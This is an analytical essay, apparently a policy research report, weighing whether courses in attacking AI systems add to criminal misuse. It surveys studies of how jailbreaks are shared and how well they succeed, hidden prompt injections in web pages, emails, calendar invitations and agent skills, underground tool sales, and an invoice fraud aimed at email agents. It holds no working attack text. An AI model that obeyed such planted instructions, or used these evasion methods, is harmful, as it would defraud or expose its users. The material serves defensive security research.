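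When Ramezanifarkhani asked a group of students how ethical hacking differed from penetration testing (testing a system at its owner's request), they answered that hacking was cool. This anecdote is about attitudes and isn't evidence that the students committed crimes. Ramezanifarkhani prefers to encourage students to think like penetration testers, who look for weaknesses to help the owner fix them. But penetration testers still have to know how to attack, so this approach changes when and how students learn to attack more than whether they learn it.

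In *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*, Hynninen says the claim that teaching people to attack creates criminals is mostly anecdotal, and that the most outspoken warnings in the literature rest on the opinions of teachers and security professionals. Hynninen taught an attack-based introductory course in Finland to students with little or no experience, the group Ramezanifarkhani worries about. Over four years, 110 students wrote at the end of the course about what they had learned. Sixty-four described learning to defend systems, and only four described learning a practical hacking skill without making its ethical purpose clear.

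These essays are weak evidence that students don't misuse the skill. Students wrote them for their teacher and could count them towards the course, so anyone planning to misuse the skill had good reason not to mention it. In the final year Hynninen added questions about legal and illegal uses of each tool, and thinks this may have led students to discuss ethics more often. The essays don't show whether the questions changed what students did outside class.

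Al-Tawil (2023), in *Ethical implications for teaching students to hack to combat cybercrime*, considers teaching students to attack the only feasible way to prepare security professionals, but concedes that teachers can't assess students' intentions or supervise them after graduation. Al-Tawil hopes that professional networks and peers will encourage good conduct. The Dutch survey offers some support for this, because students who believed that their friends committed cybercrimes were more likely to report committing them too. But this may also be because students assume that their friends are like themselves, and about half of the time they didn't know about offences that their school friends had admitted to the researchers.

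Even Trabelsi and McCoey, whose logs are the most worrying evidence in this debate, recommend teaching students to attack. They would combine attack labs with defence labs and lectures, and propose steps to reduce both misuse and the university's legal liability. Hynninen cites other teachers who want instructors to explain the law on hacking, or to allow attack exercises only under supervision, because most students don't know their university's rules on computer use. These precautions are reasonable, but instructors can supervise students only during class, and Trabelsi's students launched their attacks outside the lab.

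The beginners who practised attacks in Mink's study gained no advantage in securing a computer, so a university that postponed such practice might lose little in defensive skill. But they did seem to learn more facts about security, which a teacher might reasonably value. Postponement also depends on the university controlling access to the lessons. A student who has to wait until the third year for a course on attacking AI agents can open Microsoft's free labs or install AI Goat in the first year.

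## How jailbreaks spread without any formal teaching

People who want to attack AI systems don't have to take a course. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hobbyists have swapped jailbreaks on online forums. If would-be attackers can learn everything a course would teach from these forums, then c, the share of misusers who would have had the skill anyway, is close to 1, and training adds few attackers.

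### Copying, adapting and inventing

Suppose a teenager wants a chatbot to write something it normally refuses to write. The teenager could copy a jailbreak from a forum and paste it in without needing to understand why it works. If the chatbot still refuses, the teenager could adapt the text until it succeeds, which takes patience and some feel for what went wrong. Inventing a jailbreak means finding a weakness that nobody has described, with no working text to start from.

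A course should affect copying, adapting and inventing jailbreaks differently. It can't do much for copying if finished jailbreaks are already free to everyone. It may help more with adapting, because a practice lab shows learners at once whether a change worked. It could matter most for inventing, if it teaches people how to look for new weaknesses. So c may be close to 1 for copying and much lower for inventing.

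### What hobbyists shared in 2023

The fullest record of early jailbreak sharing, though now dated, is *Do Anything Now* (2023). It covers 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, groups on the chat service Discord, prompt-collection websites and two open datasets. Shen, Chen and colleagues identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them.

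Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once, and Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active one refined and shared 36 over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models. These counts don't distinguish people who wrote a jailbreak from people who copied one.

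Grouping the prompts by similar wording gives a better idea of how many were new. The researchers found 131 families. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and a typical small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts each. This looks like a small number of successful ideas with many variants. There may be fewer than 131 separate ideas, because two families can use the same trick in different words.

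Copying also became easier during the year. Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit supplied most of the jailbreaks, but from September more than 75% came from prompt-collection websites. Some users of these sites packaged a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service, so visitors didn't have to paste in a prompt. A jailbreak family usually reached the websites about 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

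Members of one Discord group tried to avoid detection by asking others not to post its jailbreak prompts in public. Those prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A public collection will miss any group that kept its prompts secret. Attackers without the right contacts may therefore have had access only to jailbreaks that developers could also read.

### What happened when OpenAI updated the model

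Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 larger families, on 390 questions that a model should refuse under OpenAI's rules. They asked each question five times and repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question, no jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best single jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
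| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

So in March, someone who copied the right text could get an answer to almost anything. The averages overstate how much the jailbreaks helped, because the model answered many of the questions without them, especially on subjects such as political lobbying. The jailbreaks made a much bigger difference on questions about illegal activity, raising the answer rate from 5% to 52%.

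After the November update, the model was less likely to answer a question with a well-known jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. It refused even simple arithmetic when one of these texts was attached, which suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the texts. The researchers then reworded the jailbreaks with automatic tools, and average success recovered to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. This shows that adapting the jailbreaks took little effort, but not how many hobbyists did it.

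Less popular jailbreaks survived the update somewhat better. In a sample of 129 from the smaller families, average success fell from 64% to 16%, but three still worked more than 80% of the time. A novice who copied the best-known text would probably have failed in November, while someone who followed the forums closely might still have found one that worked. A lesson that taught finished jailbreaks would go out of date in the same way, but a student who had learned to adapt them could keep doing so after an update.

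### How users choose among jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted jailbreaks up or down. In 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023, they found 76 distinct jailbreaks that a visitor could combine with any harmful request. They say a jailbreak goes "viral" on the day its net votes are highest, and they treat that day as its first appearance.

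Piet and colleagues also describe two kinds of user. Novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to total votes, so they mostly pick famous ones. Experienced users choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising, so they pick whatever is gaining attention. Piet and colleagues assumed these rules to generate realistic test data, without observing real users' choices. The rule for novices is plausible, and if it's right, novices rely on the jailbreaks that developers have had the most time to block. Measuring from the peak day also leaves out the earlier period, when a few people had a jailbreak that developers might not yet have noticed.

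To see how quickly jailbreaks changed, the researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This suggests that most later jailbreaks still resembled earlier ones, which fits the idea that people rarely invented new ones. But about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the test were drawn repeatedly from the same 76 texts, so the sampling method produced some of that resemblance.

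Piet and colleagues also question the labels in Shen and colleagues' collection. They examined 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks, apparently from a later and larger release, and accepted only about 940 as general-purpose attacks. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get explicit content out of a poorly protected model. The count of 1,405 therefore probably overstates how many reusable attacks were circulating in 2023.

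Free access didn't turn most users into attackers. In about 19,700 ordinary chatbot requests from the same months, the team found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3%. The real share is probably higher, because it checked only requests that drew a toxic reply from one model.

### Success rates since then

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, repeated the exercise with newer models. Between January and May 2025 they gathered 198 distinct attack prompts, 43% from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. The paper describes Discord as the largest source of first-seen jailbreaks, but its data are a single snapshot, so they show where the researchers found each prompt, not where it began. The 23-day delay in the 2023 data is older but better evidence of the order of events.

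Gasmi and colleagues altered each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, from 0.6% on the most resistant model to 4.1% on the least. Only 17% of the alterations worked more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. A copied jailbreak was therefore more likely to need adapting than in 2023, when the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked more than 90% of the time on several other companies' models.

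There is reason for some caution about the 2.0% figure. When the same researchers group the prompts by risk score, they report success rates of 11% and 17% without explaining the difference. An average over 71 alterations is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because that attacker will drop the ones that fail. Even at 2% per attempt, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time if the attempts were independent. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse the next.

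*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group, found a larger effect. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, averaged over all the systems and types of harm tested. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 studies used different prompts, questions and models, so their rates don't form a trend. But they suggest that a novice can no longer expect a copied jailbreak to work almost every time, as the best ones did in early 2023.

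### Whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary requests

If jailbreaks took great skill to write, their text might look different from ordinary conversation. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for such a difference. They assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, including two from hacking events at the DEF CON conference, and analysed about 104,000 of them. Their measures of complexity included length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a text can be compressed.

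The differences were tiny. Cliff's delta, the statistic the researchers used, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to score higher. The average was 0.016, which means that a random message from one group would outscore a random message from the other about 51% of the time. Only three of the 36 comparisons were above the level that statisticians usually consider negligible, so the average wasn't hiding many large differences in opposite directions. One of the three was length, with successful jailbreaks somewhat longer than normal messages. Shen and colleagues had also found that jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as other prompts, although longer ones weren't significantly more successful.

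Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. In one dataset covering many months, users' messages hardly changed, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers expect defenders to keep up with such attackers, but they call the balance fragile. They argue that academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks, and that an expert method laypeople could copy might spread before developers could respond. The same worry would apply to a course that taught expert methods to the public.

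Their definition of a jailbreak weakens this argument. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's words and the model's reply as toxic, whatever the user meant to do. An exchange of insults would qualify, while a polite request that tricked a model into writing working malware would count as normal because neither side used offensive language. Errors like these put conversations in the wrong groups, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

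The complexity of an attack's wording is also a poor measure of the skill behind it, because a short, plain sentence may be the result of weeks of experiments. And the conversations come from chatbots, mostly from 2023 and 2024, before agents were widely used. The study is good evidence that many hostile users write like everyone else, but it doesn't show how hard it is to invent an attack on an agent.

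### Copying among attacks on agents

The hobbyist pattern may not carry over to agents. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot sees at once whether the text worked and gets the result personally, but someone who plants instructions in a web page for a stranger's agent to read may never find out what happened. That makes it harder to learn by trial and error and gives hobbyists less reason to try. If the pattern doesn't carry over, fewer people would pick up the skill unaided, and a course with practice agents would add more than a course on chatbots.

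*What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that people copy successful attacks in a game where players use prompt injection against one another. After a successful attack, the victim was 8.8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use the same text on someone else than to use a comparable text circulating among other players. Players used those comparable texts only 0.03% of the time. Of the reuse over two weeks, 81% happened within the first day.

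The game also shows that an attack can be available without people knowing about it. Texts circulating nearby had almost no effect on players who hadn't received them, whereas a successful attack led about one victim in ten to copy it. A course might work the same way, by showing a working attack to people who could have found it but never looked. Then c would be lower, even for copying, than the number of free jailbreaks online suggests. The comparison isn't exact, since these players had joined a game to attack one another and most students have no such target.

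On the public web, the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted were mostly copies too, although 144 templates appeared only once. Few of the instructions were dangerous, and just 13 of more than 15,000 tried to steal data. About two-thirds of the pages with an older version available had already contained planted instructions a year earlier. But the researchers searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases, many from published descriptions of attacks. This method finds copies easily but tends to miss new instructions, so it can't show how rare new ones are.

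Google had a similar difficulty when it searched for well-known phrases, because most matches were teaching material, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. Anyone who wants a written explanation of these attacks can therefore already find one. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025, which is some evidence that published expert methods did not spread quickly, at least up to February 2026. The evidence is limited because the search left out most social media and a careful attacker would avoid familiar phrases.

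Ready-made tools may spread attacks faster than published methods do. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts are meant to make a user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source, and free tools make the technique easy to use. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspects that organised tooling produced them. With such a tool, a marketing department can carry out the attack without understanding how it works.

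Researchers have also studied malicious "skills", add-on packages that give an agent new instructions and abilities. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a set of 98,380 and attributed 54% of the activity to one actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 and found people republishing the same skill under new names. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that a set of 703 came mainly from a few large campaigns and that most reused tricks from ordinary malicious software. In these cases, a few producers were copying their own work, rather than many amateurs learning from one another. Their methods also suggest that they learned from older kinds of hacking, which a ban on courses about AI agents wouldn't affect.

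### What a course could add

Because c differs between copying, adapting and inventing, a single average can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 former students misuse what they learned. Eighty only copy, and 95% of them would have found the same texts anyway. Fifteen adapt, and 70% of them would have learned to without the course. Five invent, and only 20% of them would have learned to without it. The course therefore adds four copiers, between four and five adapters, and four inventors. If each inventor does ten times as much harm as a copier or an adapter, inventors account for about 80% of the harm the course adds, although they are only 5% of the misusers.

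This example uses a low value of c for inventors because it assumes that few people learn to invent attacks unaided. The evidence suggests this is true, with 28 persistent accounts, 11 large families and 76 reusable jailbreaks on a popular site in ten months. But the low counts may reflect a lack of need more than a lack of ability. People had little reason to look for a new jailbreak while a free one worked 99.8% of the time. The 2023 collections end within weeks of the update that blocked the popular jailbreaks, too soon to show whether more hobbyists then began to invent their own. The counts also leave out people who keep their inventions private, on criminal forums or elsewhere.

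People who invent attacks also affect risk through those who copy them. If a former student posts a new attack and 500 existing attackers copy it, the number of attackers stays the same but their attempts succeed more often. In the break-even condition, this lowers r, the fraction by which training cuts the success of all attacks. A course could therefore raise overall risk through a graduate who never attacked anyone. But a graduate who reports the same weakness to the agent's maker may help the maker block all 500 attackers.

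## Whether criminals take up attacks on AI agents

A course adds few attacks if criminals don't find the skill worth using, because each misuser will then make few attempts (a will be small).

Criminals use AI for tasks such as writing phishing emails, but that is different from attacking someone else's AI agent. News reports can blur the two. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight recorded a 67% jump in talk about AI agents, but the story is about a hacking tool that runs on stolen AI accounts.

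### What criminals discuss on open forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied criminals' conversations using a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "AI", "prompt" and "Claude", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

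Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of those 11 had more than 100 new threads in any month. The sorting was rough and left 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI without a topic.

Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to coding or hacking with AI. Those threads were longer and more detailed, but the researchers warn that they would be misleading on their own, because such discussions are rare on the forums as a whole. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

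Much of the early excitement was about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards and good at hacking. Many members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack from these chatbots or built working tools with them. The apparent makers of one product admitted that anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. The security company Rapid7 also notes that the abilities of many such tools have had little independent verification. Interest then moved to jailbreaking mainstream models, but from late 2024 members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less.

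Hughes and colleagues think that people overstate the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors. Newcomers valued the company and identity they found on the forums as much as the knowledge, and some members objected to chatbots posting there. This counts against the idea that learning from a chatbot will turn uninvolved people into hackers. It is weaker evidence about courses, because a course with classmates and a conference offers company that a chatbot doesn't. Such a course could draw in people whom Dark AI didn't keep interested, or surround them with colleagues who obey the law.

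The forums had very little discussion of attacking AI systems. Members shared news stories about companies' chatbots, but the researchers saw no practical discussion of exploiting the AI that businesses had adopted, apart from some talk of badly secured websites built with AI. The closest activity was a set of experiments by marketers who wanted chatbots to mention their brands. In late 2025, one member who was apparently planning to plant something for bots to read questioned whether the bots would process it or just collect it.

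Even if none of the 300 randomly chosen threads covered attacks on agents, up to about 1% of all the threads, or nearly 1,000, could still have done so. The 20,000 extra discussions make a number that high unlikely, although the researcher read them for immersion rather than to produce a count.

### What changed in the first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The increase of about 77,000 threads suggests that talk of AI grew quickly, although wider data collection could explain part of the increase.

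From January, forum members adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, as legitimate software companies were doing. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and members began to request and advertise add-on "skills" for agents. They used agents mostly for dull work such as maintenance and running fake accounts. These findings concern criminals' use of their own agents. The researchers describe no trade in attacks on other people's agents, though they could easily have missed a small, new trade in the 575 threads they read.

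The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, so even with more reading it would miss states, organised groups, invitation-only forums and people who don't post. Some of the conversation may also have moved to Discord and Telegram. Hughes and colleagues reply that if a technique worked well, someone would probably be selling tools or services for it on the forums. That is reasonable for mass-market crime, but a state has no reason to sell its methods, and a fraud gang has good reason to keep a profitable trick secret.

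### Tools for sale on closed forums

In July 2026, just as the Cambridge sample ended, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described such a trade on closed forums, which the sample didn't cover. Sellers there were offering tools for indirect prompt injection, at prices from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions for agents. Calendar invitations are worrying because they can enter a victim's calendar before the victim accepts them, and an assistant may then read them while summarising the day.

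It isn't clear how well these products work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process one of the sample PDFs as its maker intended. In August, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had not yet found specific attacks that used the tools, and that criminals were still exploring and testing. An advertisement may also be a scam. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams on the forums in 2026, many of them fake offers of access to Claude.

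If the tools work, their buyers won't need training, just as people who copy jailbreaks don't. Training would matter more for the few people who build the tools.

### What people plant on the public web

Two large searches show what was on the web before these advertisements appeared. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found planted instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one in 87,000. Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other user contributions. This suggests that few outsiders were using comment sections to attack a site's visitors, although a site's operator could also be a criminal.

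The researchers then sorted all 15,387 instructions, including those from two other sources, by apparent aim. Some had more than one aim, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal information or other content | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
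| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as an offensive aim, but nearly all of these instructions just tell the agent to produce junk, such as random numbers. The main targets were crawlers and data scrapers, so much of this disruption was probably also self-defence by site owners. Only 157 instructions were meant to make an agent run a damaging command. Only four of the 13 attempts at data theft sought anything other than an assistant's own hidden instructions.

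Google searched the same archive, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found few attempts at data theft, and those were crude too. Some pages contained instructions for agents to delete the user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

The 32% rise in malicious cases that Google reported over three months is harder to interpret, because the company published no counts. The number could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If the same growth continued for a year, the number would triple but might still be very small. Both searches found that serious attacks were rare and crude on the public web up to early 2026. Neither search covered email, the source of several of the more recent cases.

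### Attacks since spring 2026

Most of the prompt injections that email-security companies report target filters. Scholten and Filar (2026) of Sublime Security wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injections the company had been seeing tried to make AI security tools rate a malicious email as harmless. The company also describes criminals padding emails with innocent text for the same purpose. A researcher told IT Brew about a few dozen such cases in one week, but had not seen the method work. Proofpoint cites a similar case from Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, in which a scam page contained instructions meant to get its advertising past an AI reviewer. In these cases the criminal is trying to get past an AI check, and the intended victim is still a person.

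A few cases come closer to hijacking an agent that acts for someone. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime saw on 22 October, which also targeted email agents. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the head of the recipient's company. They contained invoices for around $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that read them.

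The October fraud would have been worth attempting even without the hidden text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang sends 10,000 such emails and ten people pay. If agents that can make payments read 2% of the emails, and 1% of those agents obey, the gang gets two more payments. That is enough to justify adding hidden text, which takes almost no effort, but not enough to make a gang give up its human victims. If such agents read 30% of the emails, the gang would get 30 extra payments, three times as many as from people. The incentive to attack agents can grow quickly as companies give agents more power, even if nobody else takes a course in attacking them.

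Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of documented victims as of May. The later emails and web pages show that criminals tried to hijack agents, but don't establish that an agent obeyed or that anyone lost money. Some losses from attacks may also go unrecognized, because a company that finds a wrong payment may blame a careless employee and never check what its agent had read.

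Criminals also offer harmful add-ons to people who use agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET identified thousands of malicious AI toolsets in the first half of 2026. This is probably the most common of the attacks described here, though it relies mostly on older techniques.

### Why criminals lag behind researchers

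Researchers keep publishing new attacks on AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Criminals may have made little use of such work because they don't want the skill or because they are slow to acquire it. If they are slow to acquire it, training could speed them up.

Proofpoint favours the first explanation, speculating that criminals have too little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The Cambridge forums fit this view. Members asked openly and often for Dark AI and jailbreaks, and they had read about attacks on agents in the news, so their silence about such attacks probably reflects a lack of interest rather than ignorance. Hughes and colleagues also describe ordinary cybercrime as a trade that runs on ready-made scripts, in which success depends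 more on logistics and marketing than on technical skill. If this explanation is right, a is close to zero for now and training adds few attacks.

The second explanation also has support. Hughes and colleagues say that the criminal underground rarely invents new kinds of attack and is much better at turning existing ones into a business. It takes them from academics, companies and governments, often after a long delay. Google expects the same pattern with attacks on AI agents. It says that criminals used to see indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and that hijacked agents often failed to carry out the attacker's commands. Agents are now more capable, and criminals can automate more of the work, so Google predicts that attacks will become more common and more sophisticated.

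Microsoft (2026) describes phishers who borrowed a way of hiding text that had become popular in prompt-injection research and used it to get past ordinary email filters. The number of messages that matched Microsoft's test for the trick rose sharply on 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. So criminals can pick up ideas from this field and use them on a large scale. But these phishers took only the part that helped their existing business, as we would expect from the first explanation.

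Even if criminals will eventually attack agents, training brings that forward only if a lack of skill is holding them back. Training doesn't make agents more likely to obey attackers or give agents access to more money. But it could help the few people who turn a published idea into a reliable product, since they have to adapt it to many agents. Criminals can also hire such people. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more underground offers to hire or partner with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. Those jobs may mostly involve using AI rather than attacking it, but the same recruiters could look for people who know how to hijack agents.

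Training that lets criminals start attacking agents sooner can do considerable harm, even if it doesn't increase the long-run rate of crime. Suppose criminals would eventually cause $10 million of losses a month by attacking agents, and training lets them start six months early. That adds $60 million to total losses. If training also made defenders ready six months earlier, it could prevent some or all of those added losses.

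A lack of incentive seems to explain the period up to mid-2026 better than a lack of skill. If many criminals had wanted the skill and couldn't get it, they would probably have discussed it on the forums, but the forums were silent. The tools on sale in July and the invoice fraud in October suggest that the incentive is growing, at least for adding these attacks to existing frauds. Skill may then become the main obstacle, so even if training made little difference in 2025, it could make more in 2028.

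### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different things that researchers could measure.

| What to measure | If criminals don't want the skill | If they want it but lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on forums | Few people ask how to attack agents | Many ask, and few get a useful answer |
| Prices of tools and specialists | Low, with few buyers | High, or rising as agents spread |
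| Timing of attacks | They rise when agents gain access to money | They rise when courses or working tools appear |
| History of those caught | Many could have attacked agents earlier | Many had only recently learned how |

So far, the requests and prices fit the first column better. Few people on the open forums ask about attacking agents, and the tools on the closed forums are cheap. A subscription at $150 a month costs $1,800 a year, so a single stolen payment of $88,000 would cover almost 49 years. If the tools work, the price can't be deterring buyers. More likely, sellers can't promise that the tools work, or there aren't yet enough agents worth attacking. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well AI models' safeguards hold by tracking what criminals charge for images the models normally refuse to make. Researchers could track the price of agent attacks in the same way.

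Timing is harder to use as evidence because agents and courses are spreading at the same time. A researcher would need places where one arrived well before the other, such as a country where banks let agents make payments before anyone taught courses in the local language. Measuring how long each published method takes to appear in a real attack would also help. Google could do this by searching newer editions of the web archive for the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

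Decoy agents would show how skilled attackers are, which counts of planted text can't. Researchers could give the decoys realistic inboxes and fake payment accounts, then record how many attacks arrive and how many would have succeeded. Many clumsy attempts would suggest that criminals want the skill but don't yet have it. If almost none arrived, a lack of interest would be the more likely explanation, provided the decoys were convincing and easy to find.

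Hughes and colleagues also call for interviews with people in these communities. An interviewer could ask fraudsters whether they had considered attacking agents, what put them off, and where they would go to learn. Court records could show how convicted attackers learned the skill, but would not cover people who considered such attacks and decided against them.

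## How much teaching adds to what a novice can do

If criminals start wanting to attack AI agents but lack the skill, the harm a course does will depend on how much skill it gives them. A two-day workshop might enable a student to hijack agents they couldn't before, or it might teach only what they could have learned in two days online. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a given resource than without it.

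Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a course, so researchers compare groups. If chance decides who takes the course, the groups should be alike on average in talent and motivation, and the average uplift is

U = S(course) − S(web)

Here S(course) is the share of the course group who succeed in a test attack, and S(web) is the share who succeed in a group that spent the same time with ordinary web access.

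### A trial that would measure uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for testing whether an AI model helps non-experts plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Several of these rules would suit a trial of a course in attacking AI agents. Participants must have some relevant knowledge but not too much, the comparison group gets public tools, graders don't know which participants had help, and the researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

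To test how much teaching helps novices attack AI agents, researchers might recruit 600 people who use chatbots but have never attacked one. Half would take a two-day course, and the other half would get the same amount of time, the same goal and a web browser. Everyone would then attack unfamiliar mock agents that have fake inboxes and payment accounts. With about 290 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30%. A second test some weeks later, on updated agents, would show whether the skill lasts.

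To measure what all public training adds, rather than what one more course adds, the researchers would also have to block the web group from using free labs such as Microsoft's and AI Goat, while still allowing forums and AI chatbots.

Gupta and colleagues asked one group to write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second, then compared the two versions to see how much the model improved the plan. But the group that never had the model did not return for the second day, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work. A trial of a course should give both groups the same amount of practice.

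Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a course on attacking AI agents. Mink's German experiment came close in design, but it compared two security courses and tested students on defence. Trials of lessons in ordinary prompt-writing show that the method is practical. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) describes a trial that compared a 45-minute lesson with a normal computing session of the same length and tested students before and after. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a similar trial that tested students again about six weeks later, on paper and without AI.

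### What people managed without lessons

An older study shows what people could do without a course. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people who had used ChatGPT before to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a detailed fake news story. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

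The self-described experts got detailed answers more often and tended to succeed more times. Some novices got only refusals. According to the abstract, users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". Many novices did succeed, but that wording leaves out the gap between the groups.

Knowing what other people had tried seems to explain part of that gap. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, and 21 then made minor changes to the request. None of these attempts worked. Only 11 experts began by simply asking, and 41 imitated existing jailbreaks. A teacher could explain this in a few minutes, so a first lesson might help novices a lot against an easy target. But some novices found methods that worked on their own, such as disguising the purpose of the request, and their attempts were more varied than the experts'.

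Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write the jailbreak. Access made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), although a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The gap between experts and novices doesn't measure how much teaching helps, because nobody was assigned to become an expert. Those who rated themselves highly may have been more talented or more persistent. Every participant received the same $15 gift card, so a novice who failed may have lost interest. The study also used only one task on one old chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how long a novice would need to learn to hijack a modern agent.

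### How players of public games progress

Games provide data on far more people. In Gandalf, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and the defences become stronger at each level. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a special version for five weeks in late 2024, with about 15,400 players. The researchers randomly assigned each player to an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot restricted to one topic, or a tool that summarises text.

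| Share of players who passed | Open chatbot | One-topic chatbot | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level, with no defence | 89.3% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Second level, with a weak defence | 62.4% | 38.4% | 25.6% |
| All three middle levels | 24.4% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| Last level, with combined defences | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Most people could therefore beat an undefended model without lessons, but very few could beat several defences at once. The summariser is the most relevant to agents because it treats the player's text as a document to process. Most players had failed by its second level, even with the advantage of seeing each result immediately.

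Against GPT-3.5 in the open chatbot, successful players needed an average of 1.4 attempts to beat the first level and 4.3 to beat the second. The few who beat the last level averaged 42 attempts.

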